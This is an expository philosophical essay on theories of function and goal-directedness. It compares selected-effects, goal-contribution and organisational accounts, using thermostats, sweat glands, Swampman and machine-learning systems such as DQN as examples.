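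According to both developed theories, the functions of artifacts are attitude-dependent. Houkes and Vermaas say that we can't analyse these functions without considering people's beliefs and actions. Preston denies that any one person's intention decides what a thing's function is, but her theory still depends on people who use things and make more of them. Under either theory, a thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard would have no function until someone found a use for it, even if it had the goal of keeping the temperature around it steady. Both theories are about artifacts, so they don't settle whether the functions of hearts are also attitude-dependent, as Searle believes.

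It also doesn't follow that a thermostat's function is whatever an observer thinks it is. A visitor to the greenhouse may see a thermostat with no heater and conclude that the gardener forgot to connect one. He is wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone else in the village agreed with him. *Knowledge of artefact functions* explains that we learn what artefacts are for mainly from other people's testimony, within a social division of labour. The visitor can correct his mistake by asking the gardener or reading the instructions she left for her neighbour.

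Sometimes the people who made and used a device can no longer be asked what it was for. Divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism, a corroded set of ancient Greek bronze gears, from a shipwreck in 1901, and some early investigators took it for an astrolabe, an instrument for measuring the positions of stars. X-ray images later revealed gearing that could model the motions of the sun and moon and predict eclipses. If the mechanism's function depended on the attitudes of its makers and users, the investigators who called it an astrolabe were mistaken even though those attitudes had been inaccessible for about two thousand years.

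## Functions given by a history of selection

The human body holds its core temperature at about 37 °C. When it gets too warm, sweat glands wet the skin, which cools as the sweat evaporates. When it gets too cold, the muscles shiver and give off heat. Physiologists say that sweat glands have the function of cooling the body, much as an engineer would say that a heater has the function of warming a room. But nobody designed or installed the body's temperature control, and people sweated before anyone asked what sweating was for.

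According to the selected-effects theory, sweat glands get their function from their history of selection. Some of our ancestors sweated more effectively than others and so coped better with heat. They left more offspring, who inherited their glands. We have sweat glands today partly because earlier ones cooled the animals that had them, so cooling is their function, whether or not anyone intended or noticed this. Sweat also stings the eyes, but that isn't a function of the glands because it doesn't help to explain why they are there.

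### Wright's definition

Most versions of the theory build on the definition that Wright gave in the 1970s. An item X has the function Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

The bimetallic strip meets both of Wright's conditions, since it is in the thermostat because it works the switch, and its presence results in the switch working. The belt buckle that stopped a bullet meets only the second condition, because stopping bullets isn't why it was on the belt. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, counts Wright's attention to such lucky accidents as real progress. On Wright's view, a lucky contribution to a goal isn't a function either.

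The first condition doesn't require an effect to bring about its own cause. A gland has to exist before it can cool anyone, but the cooling done by earlier glands can help explain why later ones exist. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates this kind of explanation with zebra stripes. The leading hypothesis is that biting flies avoid landing on stripes. If so, earlier stripes deterred flies, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and this is part of why zebras in general have stripes now. Garson doubts that selection also explains why one particular zebra is striped, which seems to depend on the genes it inherited and how it developed.

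### The leaking hose

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described things that meet Wright's conditions but seem to have no function. Garson recounts two of them in *Function and Teleology*. In the first, a laboratory hose leaks a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that is hardly its function. In the second, obesity can make a person less active, which helps to keep the person obese, yet nobody would say that obesity has the function of preventing exercise. Godfrey-Smith adapts the idea to a small rock in a fast stream, which would wash away if it weren't holding up a larger one.

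The usual reply is that these things persist because of their effects, but no process selected them. The leak, for example, wasn't selected over other leaks for being better at knocking out scientists. If a function requires selection, then the leak, the obesity and the rock have no function. But this requirement also makes the definition less general, because Wright meant it to cover artifacts as well as organs, and it isn't obvious that artifacts undergo selection.

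### Copies of what worked

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how a present fact about what a thing does could cause it to be there now. Her own definition refers explicitly to the past. Roughly, an item has the "proper function" of doing F if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
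2. Something whose own function is to do F produced it, and normally does F by producing items like it.

Sweat glands meet the first condition. Things that meet the second have what Millikan calls derived functions. For example, suppose a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal by matching its surroundings. If the chameleon sits on an unusual carpet, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no history of its own, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon.

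Karen Neander's version is closer to evolutionary biology. Under her 1991 definition, which Buller quotes in *Etiological theories*, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever parts of that type did that increased the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives. Neander's definition covers sweat glands but not thermostats, while Millikan's also covers artifacts, words and customs.

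An objection to both versions is that when William Harvey announced in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, he can't have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for doing so, because Darwin published his theory more than two centuries later. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Water, similarly, was H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. Neander rejects this defence, arguing in *Functions as Selected Effects* that analysing concepts has an important role in philosophy of science. Amundson and Lauder explain in *Function without purpose* that the concept she analyses is the one evolutionary biologists use, so Harvey's usage doesn't count against her. But unlike Millikan's reply, this makes Neander's version depend on how biologists talk, and Garson reports that they often use "function"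 for a trait's present survival value, or simply for whatever a part can do.

### Malfunction

On both versions, an item's history determines what it is supposed to do, and its present condition determines whether it can. A blocked sweat gland can't cool the body, but it still has the function of cooling because it comes from a line of glands that natural selection favoured for cooling, so it is malfunctioning. Fish skin doesn't sweat either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it never had that function.

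Other theories can also account for some malfunctions. Godfrey-Smith points out that on Cummins's theory, which defines functions by contributions to a larger system, a part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of its kind do there. This works for a single blocked gland. But Millikan argues that we can't rely on what is typical, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate. If a disease blocked everyone's sweat glands tomorrow, we could detect the malfunction by comparing the glands with their history, but not by comparing them with each other.

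History adds a standard for malfunction to an account of goals. For example, we could confirm that a feverish patient's temperature setting has risen by cooling the patient and watching for shivering, but that test wouldn't show whether the higher setting is a malfunction. On the selected-effects theory, that depends on whether our ancestors survived infections more often because their temperature rose. If they did, the system may be working as it should during a fever; otherwise, the infection has disrupted it.

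The theory also needs a limit on how far back selection counts. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has only a small cyst where its ancestors had eyes. Biologists regard the cyst as a remnant with no function rather than a failed eye, even though selection once favoured eyes for seeing. Many defenders therefore count only recent selection. The philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed defining "recent" by how long a useless trait would take to start shrinking, given the population's size and mutation rate. If a trait has lasted longer than that without shrinking, some benefit has probably maintained it.

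### Selection within one lifetime

Natural selection works over generations, but animals also acquire new behaviour during their lives. A rat in a cage may run, jump and pull a lever, and then pull the lever more often because only the lever brings food. Many defenders of the theory accept that such trial-and-error learning can create functions. Garson extends the idea in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, where he defines a trait's function as the activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than its alternatives in a population.

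Garson's main example of lasting longer is the competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In experiments reported in 1963, Wiesel and Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most of the cells in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the cover came off. Kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that could respond to either eye, which suggests that the covered eye's connections hadn't just withered from disuse. The researchers concluded that connections from the open eye displace those from the covered one. Garson says that the surviving connections acquire the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, since that is why they survived. If damage later prevents one of them from carrying the information, it malfunctions.

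Learned behaviour can malfunction in the same way. Garson mentions an infant who learns that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a softer one. If the infant then becomes hoarse and can only croak, its crying no longer does what the infant learned to use it for.

Some defenders think this extension isn't needed. Synapses don't copy themselves, so they can't meet Millikan's first condition, but they can have derived functions if they come from a brain process that evolved to adapt the animal to its surroundings. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends this answer and argues that critics have misunderstood Millikan's theory. Garson finds the answer roundabout. He asks why lasting longer should count for less than producing copies, when both can explain why something is there.

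One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet resisting erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson replied that the rocks aren't a population, because one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander then gave the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves. Garson added the requirement that each member of a population affect many others, not just its neighbours, but critics pointed out that rocks in a tumbling machine meet it. Garson has since accepted that his definition needs revising.

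The problem extends beyond Garson's version. Clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection that includes copying, yet a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning. So even if selection is necessary for a function, it may not be sufficient.

### Does copying thermostats select them?

Manufacturers vary existing thermostats, drop the models that leave rooms cold and copy the ones that customers keep buying, so a design's success depends on what earlier devices did. Under Millikan's first condition, a thermostat made this way has the function of controlling a heater because its predecessors controlled heaters and manufacturers copied them for that reason.

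People's preferences are part of the history of thermostats but not of sweat glands. But peahens' preferences are also part of the history of the peacock's tail, and Garson argues that such cases don't make functions depend on minds in the way that matters. Even if minds took part in the selection, the function depends on what happened and not on anyone's present interests or values. If everyone forgot what thermostats were for, existing thermostats would keep their function. Preston similarly holds that an artifact's function comes from a pattern of past use, whatever its present owner thinks.

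The first device of a new kind, such as Drebbel's damper, is a problem here, as it was for Preston, because it isn't a copy of anything. Some theorists say that inventors select designs in their heads, by imagining several and building the best one. But an inventor who thinks of the right design at once hasn't selected anything, and the device still seems to have a function. Garson, like Godfrey-Smith, treats the theory as one about biology, so it doesn't have to explain artifacts. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot had taken a broader view at the start of the twentieth century. According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Goblot counted both intelligent design and natural selection as forms of selection.

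Millikan can say that the damper has a derived function. She argues that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. Drebbel's intention had the function of producing a damper that would control the heat, so the damper had the function of controlling the heat even if it stuck on the first day. This seems to give the right answer, but only by appealing again to the inventor's intention. Evolution may explain how people came to have intentions, but this damper gets its function from Drebbel's intention.

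### A thermostat made by accident

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together a thermostat that is identical, molecule for molecule, to one from a shop. The storm also connects its thermostat to a heater in one room, and an electrician connects the shop's thermostat to a heater in another. Both dials point to 20 °C. When someone opens a window in either room, the heater there runs longer and the room returns to 20 °C.

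On the system-property theory, both heating systems have the same goal, because they compensate for the same disturbances. On the selected-effects theory, only the thermostat from the shop has a function. If both switches stick closed and both rooms warm towards 50 °C, the thermostat from the shop has malfunctioned, while the accidental one has only changed, because it was never supposed to do anything. If instead a lamp warms each sensor while the room gets cold, only the shop thermostat's reading is wrong, because only that thermostat is supposed to measure the room.

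Millikan accepts this kind of result. She discusses an accidental double of a person, and says its apparent heart has no function and its scratching has no purpose. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In her view, complicated feedback mechanisms are a sign of purpose but aren't what makes something purposeful, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid. She adds that the sign is reliable, because in the real world everything with complicated feedback has the right kind of history.

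Rock weathering may be a counterexample to that last claim. When the Earth warms, rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. This negative feedback regulates temperature, but no history of selection produced it. Millikan could reply that it isn't complicated enough to count, but then she would need to say how much complexity the sign requires.

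She also intends her definition to cover purposes in general, so she would deny that the accidental thermostat has a goal, at least if having a goal means having a purpose. Her argument is less persuasive for goals than for functions. To predict how the room's temperature will change when someone opens a window, we need to know what the system compensates for, and both systems compensate for the same things. We need their histories only to say whether they are working as they should.

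Critics conclude that the theory ties function too closely to origin. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, calls that link unrealistic. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a less extreme example, in which a screw falls into a machine and happens to make a connection that the machine needs to run, though the designer didn't know this. Kitcher says that the screw has the function of making the connection, and Godfrey-Smith disagrees. He allows that it has a function in Cummins's sense, since it helps to explain how the machine works, but not in Wright's sense, since making the connection isn't why the screw is there. The same distinction applies to the accidental thermostat, which contributes to the heating system just as the other one does, although its contribution doesn't explain how it got there.

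Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is the best-known accidental double. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it wouldn't mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it had never learned the words by dealing with the things they stand for. He was concerned with thought and language, but selected-effects theorists face the same question about whether the replica's organs have functions.

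If Swampman's sweat glands failed on a hot day, he would collapse like anyone else, and a doctor would treat him. It seems perverse to tell the doctor that nothing has gone wrong with the glands, as the theory implies. But part of the resistance to this answer may come from concern for Swampman, who appears to suffer. Overheating is certainly bad for him, but it doesn't follow that his glands were supposed to prevent it. The accidental thermostat is a better test because it has no thoughts or welfare, and the theory's answer is easier to accept in its case.

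A function can also appear in a copy when the original had none. If a manufacturer copied the accidental thermostat because it held the temperature well, the copies would have the function of controlling a heater. On Millikan's first condition, the sweat glands of Swampman's children would also have a function if those glands existed partly because Swampman's own had kept him alive.

### New traits

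Real traits raise the same problem as Swampman, because every trait that evolved was once new. The first animal with a gland that cooled it by sweating got the benefit by luck, so on the selected-effects theory the gland had no function. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, avoid this result with a forward-looking theory, on which a trait's function depends on its present propensity to succeed under selection. A useful new gland therefore has a function from the start. But a blocked gland can no longer cool the animal, and they must explain why it still has that function. Godfrey-Smith prefers to keep the theory historical and to call the new gland's effect a lucky benefit.

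His example of fruit flies shows why we might want to separate luck from function. Fruit flies that develop in the heat become smaller adults, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism, and small flies dry out more easily. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the small flies live where they are less likely to dry out. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, and the same effect harms the flies. If we said that the effect of heat on the Middle Eastern flies had the function of matching their size to the humidity, we would be treating a coincidence as an adaptation.

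### The frog's dinner

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. In the past, a snap that caught a small, dark, moving thing usually also caught a fly, and so food. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains why selection favoured the snapping.

Many philosophers approach the question using Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for, though *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that some of them misapply it. If a sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls are green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. A frog that caught a small dark seed in the wind gained nothing, while a frog that caught a nourishing beetle did as well as one that caught a fly. This suggests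 that selection favoured snapping because it brought in food.

But frogs got that food by aiming at small dark moving things. The aiming was a step towards being fed, whereas greenness had no effect on what passed through the sieve. Sober's distinction can rule out an effect that merely accompanied the useful one, but it gives no way to choose between successive steps that were both useful. Okasha found no single function in a causal chain for the same reason.

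The choice determines whether the frog's snap at the pellet succeeded. It did if the tongue's function is to catch small dark moving things, but not if its function is to catch food. This isn't a serious problem for functions themselves, since the tongue can have both, and the snap then completed one step and failed at the next. The problem is harder for philosophers who want functions to determine what the frog's brain represents, because they usually hope for a single answer. Bergman (2024) argues that even they can accept some indeterminacy.

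The thermostat raises a similar question, since it normally keeps both its sensor and the room at 20 °C, but here the history gives a clearer answer. Customers complained when their living rooms were cold, even if the sensor by the fireplace was at the right temperature. So manufacturers copied thermostats because the devices kept rooms warm, and keeping the sensor at 20 °C was only a means to that end.

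### What selection settles without an observer

If a history of selection is enough to give a trait a function, sweat glands would have one even if nobody had ever studied them. Garson says that functions are as much a part of nature as gravity or mass. Searle argues that the history contains only causes, and that we add the function because we value survival. Even if Searle is wrong, it is unclear whether the history determines a single function regardless of who describes it.

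Part of the difficulty is that selection happens in a population, and people can draw a population's boundaries as they like. "The wolf population of Idaho", for example, follows a state border that wolves don't recognize. Garson therefore requires the members to affect one another's chances of survival or reproduction, and whether they do doesn't depend on an investigator's decision. But they can affect one another more or less closely, and he reports that functions might then come in degrees too. Griffiths similarly defines recent selection using facts about mutation and population size, although someone still has to decide how much shrinking of a trait to look for.

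Okasha's point about causal chains leaves more choice about which effect to call the function. Sweating cools the skin and so protects the brain from overheating. A biologist could call either effect "the" function, so the choice depends partly on how the biologist describes the chain. But stinging the eyes is not a function of sweat glands, however someone describes the history of selection.

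## When a function is also a goal

The selected-effects theory has trouble with the first animal cooled by a sweat gland, because on that theory a gland with no history of selection has no function. The goal-contribution theory handles this case easily, because it takes an item's function to be what the item contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. If the animal was already keeping its temperature steady, for example by panting, the new gland helped it do so, and cooling was the gland's function from the start.

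Tugby sets out two versions from the 1970s. In Nagel's version, an item $i$ belongs to a system $S$ in an environment $E$. If $F$ is a function of $i$, then $S$ must be directed towards some goal $G$, and $F$ must help $S$ reach or maintain $G$. For the bimetallic strip, $S$ is the heated room with its thermostat, $F$ is working the switch, and $G$ is a temperature of 20 °C. The switch also clicks, but clicking isn't a function because it doesn't help maintain the temperature.

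Christopher Boorse added a time to the formula, so that an item X performs the function Z at time $t$ if X is doing Z at $t$ and this contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system. If a soldier's pocketbook stops a bullet, it performs the function of a shield at that moment, because it contributes to his goal of staying alive. Boorse distinguished performing a function from having one, which requires an item to make the same contribution often enough. Pocketbooks rarely stop bullets, so shielding isn't a function they have. This distinction separates functions from lucky accidents, as Wright's theory does, but it doesn't depend on why the item is there.

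### The moon and the tides

Fred Adams defended the goal-contribution theory in 1979 as a way to avoid counting too many effects as functions. On Cummins's theory, the moon seems to have the function of moving the tides, because it contributes to the rise and fall of the sea. Adams replied that an effect is a function only if it serves a goal. The moon and the sea don't have the goal of keeping the tides going, since nothing in either would compensate if the moon's pull weakened.

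But barnacles feed when the tide covers them, so the moon does contribute to one of their goals. Tugby suggests excluding items that aren't part of the relevant system. That would exclude the moon, but also the soldier's pocketbook. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) makes a clearer distinction. It reserves "function" for things that an organism itself produces and maintains, and calls oxygen, food and gravity merely useful to it. The moon is merely useful to barnacles in this sense, and the pocketbook would be merely useful to the soldier, although the account is limited to biological traits.

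Berent Enç and Adams later took up a different problem in *Functions and Goal Directedness* (1992). The thermostat from the shop and its accidental double behave in exactly the same way, so if only one of them has a function, it is unclear what that function could explain. Enç and Adams found no easy answer in either historical or forward-looking theories. They proposed that having a function matters because it changes how we classify the things we want to explain, not because it works through any special causal mechanism. For example, we can class a stuck switch as a breakdown, along with a burst boiler and a blocked sweat gland, and look for an explanation of breakdowns.

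Enç and Adams also hold that a system's dispositions alone don't determine its goal-directedness. This conflicts with the system-property theory, on which the two thermostats must have the same goal. If Enç and Adams are right, explaining functions through goals doesn't by itself make functions independent of history.

### Two recent versions

Tugby argues that functions ultimately depend on goals, but he leaves open what the goals are. This lets him accept the historical explanations that selected-effects theorists give. A trait's past contribution to its owners' fitness helps to explain why the trait is common now, but that history is not part of what "function" means.

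Boorse's version might even cover the fruit flies whose X chromosome disrupts the sperm carrying a Y. Losing those sperm does nothing for the fly, but one effect can contribute to the goals of several systems. In Boorse's example, a bird's eating insects contributes to the survival of the bird, its species and its genes, and perhaps also to a stable population of insects. Losing the sperm could similarly serve a goal of the X chromosome, but only if the chromosome has a goal, and it isn't obvious that a chromosome compensates for anything, as a system with a goal would.

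In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini restrict the theory to the goals of organisms, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to these goals, at an appropriate rate and in appropriate situations. They imagine someone whose headache sends him to a pharmacy while a bomb destroys his office. The headache saves his life, but headaches don't regularly save people from bombs, so this isn't their function. By contrast, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest an unfamiliar sugar can have a function before selection has favoured it.

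Dong and Piccinini, unlike Boorse, don't rely on goal-directed systems, because they doubt that goal-directedness is either necessary or sufficient for functions. They describe the four goals as things that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing, so they don't have to decide which systems compensate for disturbances. But a "goal" in this sense is closer to a condition of existence than to an outcome that a system corrects its behaviour to reach.

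### Noses and stopped hearts

Neither a wooden spoon nor a badly diseased heart can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Boorse explained the difference by comparing each item with others of its type, since hearts typically pump blood and spoons don't. On his account, an organ's normal function is the contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical of such organs in an age group of one sex of a species.

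Karen Neander objected that a typical contribution can be a matter of luck. Noses hold up spectacles, and if most people came to wear them, Boorse would have to call holding them up a normal function of the nose. Boorse accepted that result, pointing out that sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and it doesn't seem absurd to call digging a function of flippers even if they didn't evolve for it.

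Mossio and colleagues offer a compromise: the nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and supporting spectacles may be a secondary function, because someone who sees better may be better able to maintain the body that maintains the nose. The objection to Boorse probably depends on the fact that noses don't exist because of spectacles, but his theory is about what noses contribute, not why they exist.

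An epidemic that stopped most hearts would be a more serious problem, because pumping would no longer be typical and the stopped hearts would no longer count as defective. Boorse replied that we should consider a longer period. If the whole Earth went dark for two days, we would still consider seeing a normal function of eyes. According to Tugby, Boorse seems to have had in mind a period of anywhere between two lifetimes and a millennium.

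A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose the epidemic stops nine hearts in ten, machines keep the patients alive, and the size of the population doesn't change. If nearly all hearts worked before the epidemic, then after $t$ years the average share of working hearts over a period of $W$ years is

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{W}$$

Let "typical" mean more than half. If the period $W$ is 150 years, or about two lifetimes, pumping stops being typical after 83 years. If $W$ is 1,000 years, it stops being typical after 556. So a heart that stopped in the hundredth year of the epidemic would be defective if $W$ is 1,000 years but not if $W$ is 150, even though the heart's condition is the same.

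The selected-effects theory also allows functions to lapse, as in the remnant eyes of cave fish, but Griffiths's cut-off for recent selection at least depends on mutation and population size. Boorse's reply also weakens one of the main attractions of his theory, because if what a heart is supposed to do depends on what hearts did centuries ago, present contributions aren't enough to explain malfunction.

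### Goals within larger systems

A coat peg has a function because people use it in pursuing their goals, but it has no goal of its own. Tugby points out that more complex parts can have both a function and a goal. The body's temperature control has the goal of keeping the core at about 37 °C. This is also its function in the body, because the organs work well at that temperature, which contributes to the person's survival.

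Suppose a system $S_1$ with the goal $G_1$ belongs to a larger system $S_2$ with the goal $G_2$. If reaching $G_1$ contributes to $G_2$, then reaching $G_1$ is a function of $S_1$ within $S_2$. The larger system may itself belong to another, but the series has to end somewhere. Tugby reports some consensus among biologists that the overall goal of an organism is fitness, meaning survival and perhaps reproduction. A wild swallow's survival need not serve the goal of any larger system, so it can be a goal without being a function.

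The theory depends on the series of functions ending in a goal. If we had to explain every function by the function of a larger system, the explanation would never be complete. A goal at the top can complete it if we can identify that goal without mentioning functions.

Reaching a smaller goal doesn't always serve the larger one. A heating system that holds an empty house at 20 °C reaches its goal but makes nobody comfortable. On Boorse's formula, the system has the function of providing comfort because it does so on most days, but it isn't performing that function while the house is empty. The goals of different parts can also compete. During hard exercise, blood flows to the muscles and digestion slows. Dong and Piccinini say this isn't a malfunction, because the body has limited resources and its immediate needs take priority.

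Mossio and colleagues report the criticism that if goals are defined cybernetically, the theory may count dysfunctional behaviour as functional. For example, when the lamp beside the thermostat warms the sensor, keeping the heater off helps to hold the sensor at 20 °C. If that is the goal, the switch is performing its function even though the people in the room are cold. To explain what has gone wrong, we have to consider the residents' goal of being comfortable, because holding the sensor at 20 °C no longer contributes to it.

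In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that all goals must originate in an agent, and that the functions of artifacts presuppose agents' goals. His view gives the right standard for judging the thermostat's reading. But if we recognised only the residents' goal, we still could not predict what the heating system will do without knowing which variable it keeps steady.

Even if an artifact's function depends on an agent's goal, the agent may not know about the function. Bigelow and Pargetter describe toolmakers who copy a tool's shape because tools like it work well, without realising that the shape improves the balance. On the goal-contribution theory, the shape of a hammer can have the function of balancing it because balance helps people drive nails, which they want to do.

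### Correcting the outcome itself

So an outcome can be both a function and a goal, but we still need to know when an item itself pursues its function. The table applies four plausible conditions to three examples.

| Condition | Coat peg | Thermostat with its heater | Body-temperature control |
|---|---|---|---|
| It corrects errors in the outcome that is its function | No | Yes for the temperature at its sensor, but not for comfort | Yes for core temperature |
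| It produces the outcome robustly, and past success explains why it is there | Only the part about past success | Yes, if success through its makers counts | Yes |
| Its own survival depends on the outcome | No | Usually not | Yes |
| It can revise its own set point | No, it has none | Not in a simple model | Yes, as in a fever |

The most direct condition for a function to also be a goal is that the item corrects errors in the outcome it has the function of producing. A coat peg does not meet this condition. Its function is to keep coats off the floor, but it does not put back a coat that slips off.

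Whether the heating system meets the condition depends on the function. Keeping the room at 20 °C is close to being both a function and a goal, because the system corrects the room's temperature, at least while the sensor measures it accurately. Providing comfort is only a function, because the system doesn't respond to anyone's comfort.

The body's temperature control is a better example of a function that is also a goal, because it corrects the core temperature itself. But the goal matches only one function in a chain of functions. A steady temperature also has the function of keeping the organs working, and if a poison damaged the organs without changing their temperature, the temperature control would have no error to correct.

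This condition might seem too strict, because a snake's goal is to catch the frog even when it strikes too quickly to change course. The answer may be to consider a longer period, since a snake that misses can strike again. For an animal that gets only one chance, we would have to appeal to what it would have done if it could have tried again, which raises the difficulties of defining goals by counterfactuals.

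### Robust outcomes and past success

In 2018, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a more demanding kind of function, the task function. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, in a range of conditions, and if past success in producing it explains why the system does so now. Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Shea allows this explanation to come from learning from feedback as well as from natural selection. Both processes can build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly.

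People make coat pegs because earlier pegs held up coats, so a peg meets the requirement of past success if we count copying by manufacturers. Whether it meets the robustness requirement is less obvious. A peg bends under a coat until it pushes up with a force equal to the coat's weight, and it bends slightly more under a heavy overcoat than under a light jacket. In a sense, the peg adjusts its force to reach the same outcome with different coats. We can exclude the peg by requiring, as with the pendulum, that the correction use energy from a source other than the disturbance. The peg fails this test because the coat's weight bends it.

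A thermostat produces a steady temperature in many kinds of weather, and manufacturers copy thermostats that have done this well. But the device doesn't learn, so past success affects it only through its makers. The accidental thermostat is as robust but has no task function, because no past success explains why it exists. Body-temperature control meets both requirements, robustness and a history of success, since sweating and shivering work in different conditions and natural selection favoured both.

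A task function is more than an accidental benefit, but it isn't always a goal. An outcome can be robust and have the right history without being one that the system corrects. Thermostats keep ordinary houses comfortable in all sorts of weather, and manufacturers copy them for that reason. Comfort therefore seems to be a task function, even though the thermostat can't detect whether anyone is comfortable. Protection from fish may similarly be a task function of the plankton's migration without being one of its goals.

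Butlin also argues that goals require a particular kind of history. He treats functions and goals as two different standards for judging an activity. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned by comparing its label for each image with the correct one, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, received the score instead of the correct move. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen next, so it could learn to make a move that earned nothing immediately but led to points later. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has a function but no goal, while DQN is an agent with goals. He also says that a system trained only to copy DQN's moves wouldn't be an agent, since its training wasn't sensitive to the later effects of those moves. Under the system-property theory, the copy would have goals if it compensated for disturbances in the same way as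 the original.

### Depending on success

A thermostat gains nothing from keeping a room warm. If the heater fails and the room cools to 5 °C, the thermostat remains on the wall undamaged. A person whose core temperature falls too far will die, and their body's temperature control will stop working too. This suggests that a function is goal-like if the system's own survival depends on it.

Mossio and colleagues develop this idea partly in response to an objection that Christensen and Bickhard made to the selected-effects theory in 2002. Christensen and Bickhard argued that if functions depend only on history, we learn nothing about what an organ contributes to the body now by attributing a function to it. Mossio and colleagues look for a standard in the system's present organisation instead.

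Mossio and colleagues begin with a candle flame. Its heat vaporises wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning. The hot gases rise, carrying away combustion products and drawing in fresh oxygen. The flame thus helps to maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of circular dependence organisational closure. They argue that it gives the system a standard of its own, because the system must behave in this way or cease to exist. Its goal states are the stable states in which it can exist, not just any states to which it returns.

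For its parts to have functions, a system must also produce distinct structures that contribute to its survival in different ways. A cell's membrane keeps the right concentration of chemicals inside, for example, while its DNA provides the template for making proteins. A trait has a function if three conditions hold:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
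3. The system produces different structures that contribute in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, the body produces and maintains the heart, and many other organs make different contributions. A contribution doesn't have to be essential to survival. A person who loses their sight can still live, but has to find new ways to move around and get food.

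A flame fails the third condition, because its ingredients all help to produce a single pattern. Mossio and colleagues therefore deny that its parts have functions. But by their own definition of goal states, steady burning seems to be one, so the flame would have a goal but no functions. They could also require distinct structures for goals, but they would then need to explain why a system with a goal must have several parts that contribute in different ways.

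Reproduction is hard to explain in terms of self-maintenance. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. Reaching the spawning ground is surely one of their goals, but it doesn't help them survive. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive traits don't help to maintain the individual that has them. A defender of the self-maintenance view could treat parents and offspring as one larger system that maintains itself. Dong and Piccinini don't need this answer, because they already list reproduction as a goal.

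Some artifacts also depend on their own success. In a house with water-filled radiators, a frost thermostat turns on the boiler before the pipes can freeze. If it fails, the pipes may burst and disable the heating system. An electric heater has no water to freeze, but the same thermostat would switch it on at the same temperature and compensate for the same disturbances. Both systems are therefore directed at the same temperature, even though only one risks frozen pipes. Dependence on success seems to determine whether reaching a goal is good for a system, not whether the system has that goal.

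### Changing the set point

A coat peg has no set point, and a simple thermostat keeps whatever set point it is given. The body can raise its own temperature set point, as it does in a fever. A system that can change its own set point seems to have a stronger claim to a goal of its own.

But such changes are easy to build into a machine. A thermostat with a motion sensor could lower its own set point to 15 °C whenever the house was empty, following a fixed rule that a designer gave it. A faulty thermostat whose set point drifted at random would also be changing its goal, and nobody would think that the fault made the goal more its own.

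It matters more whether the changes correct for anything. Suppose a thermostat has buttons marked "too cold" and "too warm", which raise or lower the set point by half a degree. A lamp makes the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room. With the set point at 20 °C, the room averages 17 °C, and the people in it press "too cold". If they feel comfortable at 20 °C, they will press it six times, raising the set point to 23 °C and the room's average to 20 °C. The thermostat now compensates for an error that its original loop couldn't detect.

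Comfort was a function of the old thermostat but not one of its goals. It is closer to being a goal of the new one, because discomfort causes changes that reduce the discomfort. The new thermostat still can't detect comfort directly, so a child playing with the buttons could make everyone too hot. Even so, revising a set point is useful evidence of a further goal when the revisions are themselves error correction at a higher level.

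In the body, the changes may serve survival. If a higher temperature helps people overcome infections, a fever departs from the usual 37 °C to serve that larger goal. Dong and Piccinini mention a later version of the organisational account, by Mossio and Bich, which holds that organisms are purposive because they regulate their own activity in this way. But the fever could follow a rule that evolution fixed, much as the motion sensor follows one that a designer fixed.

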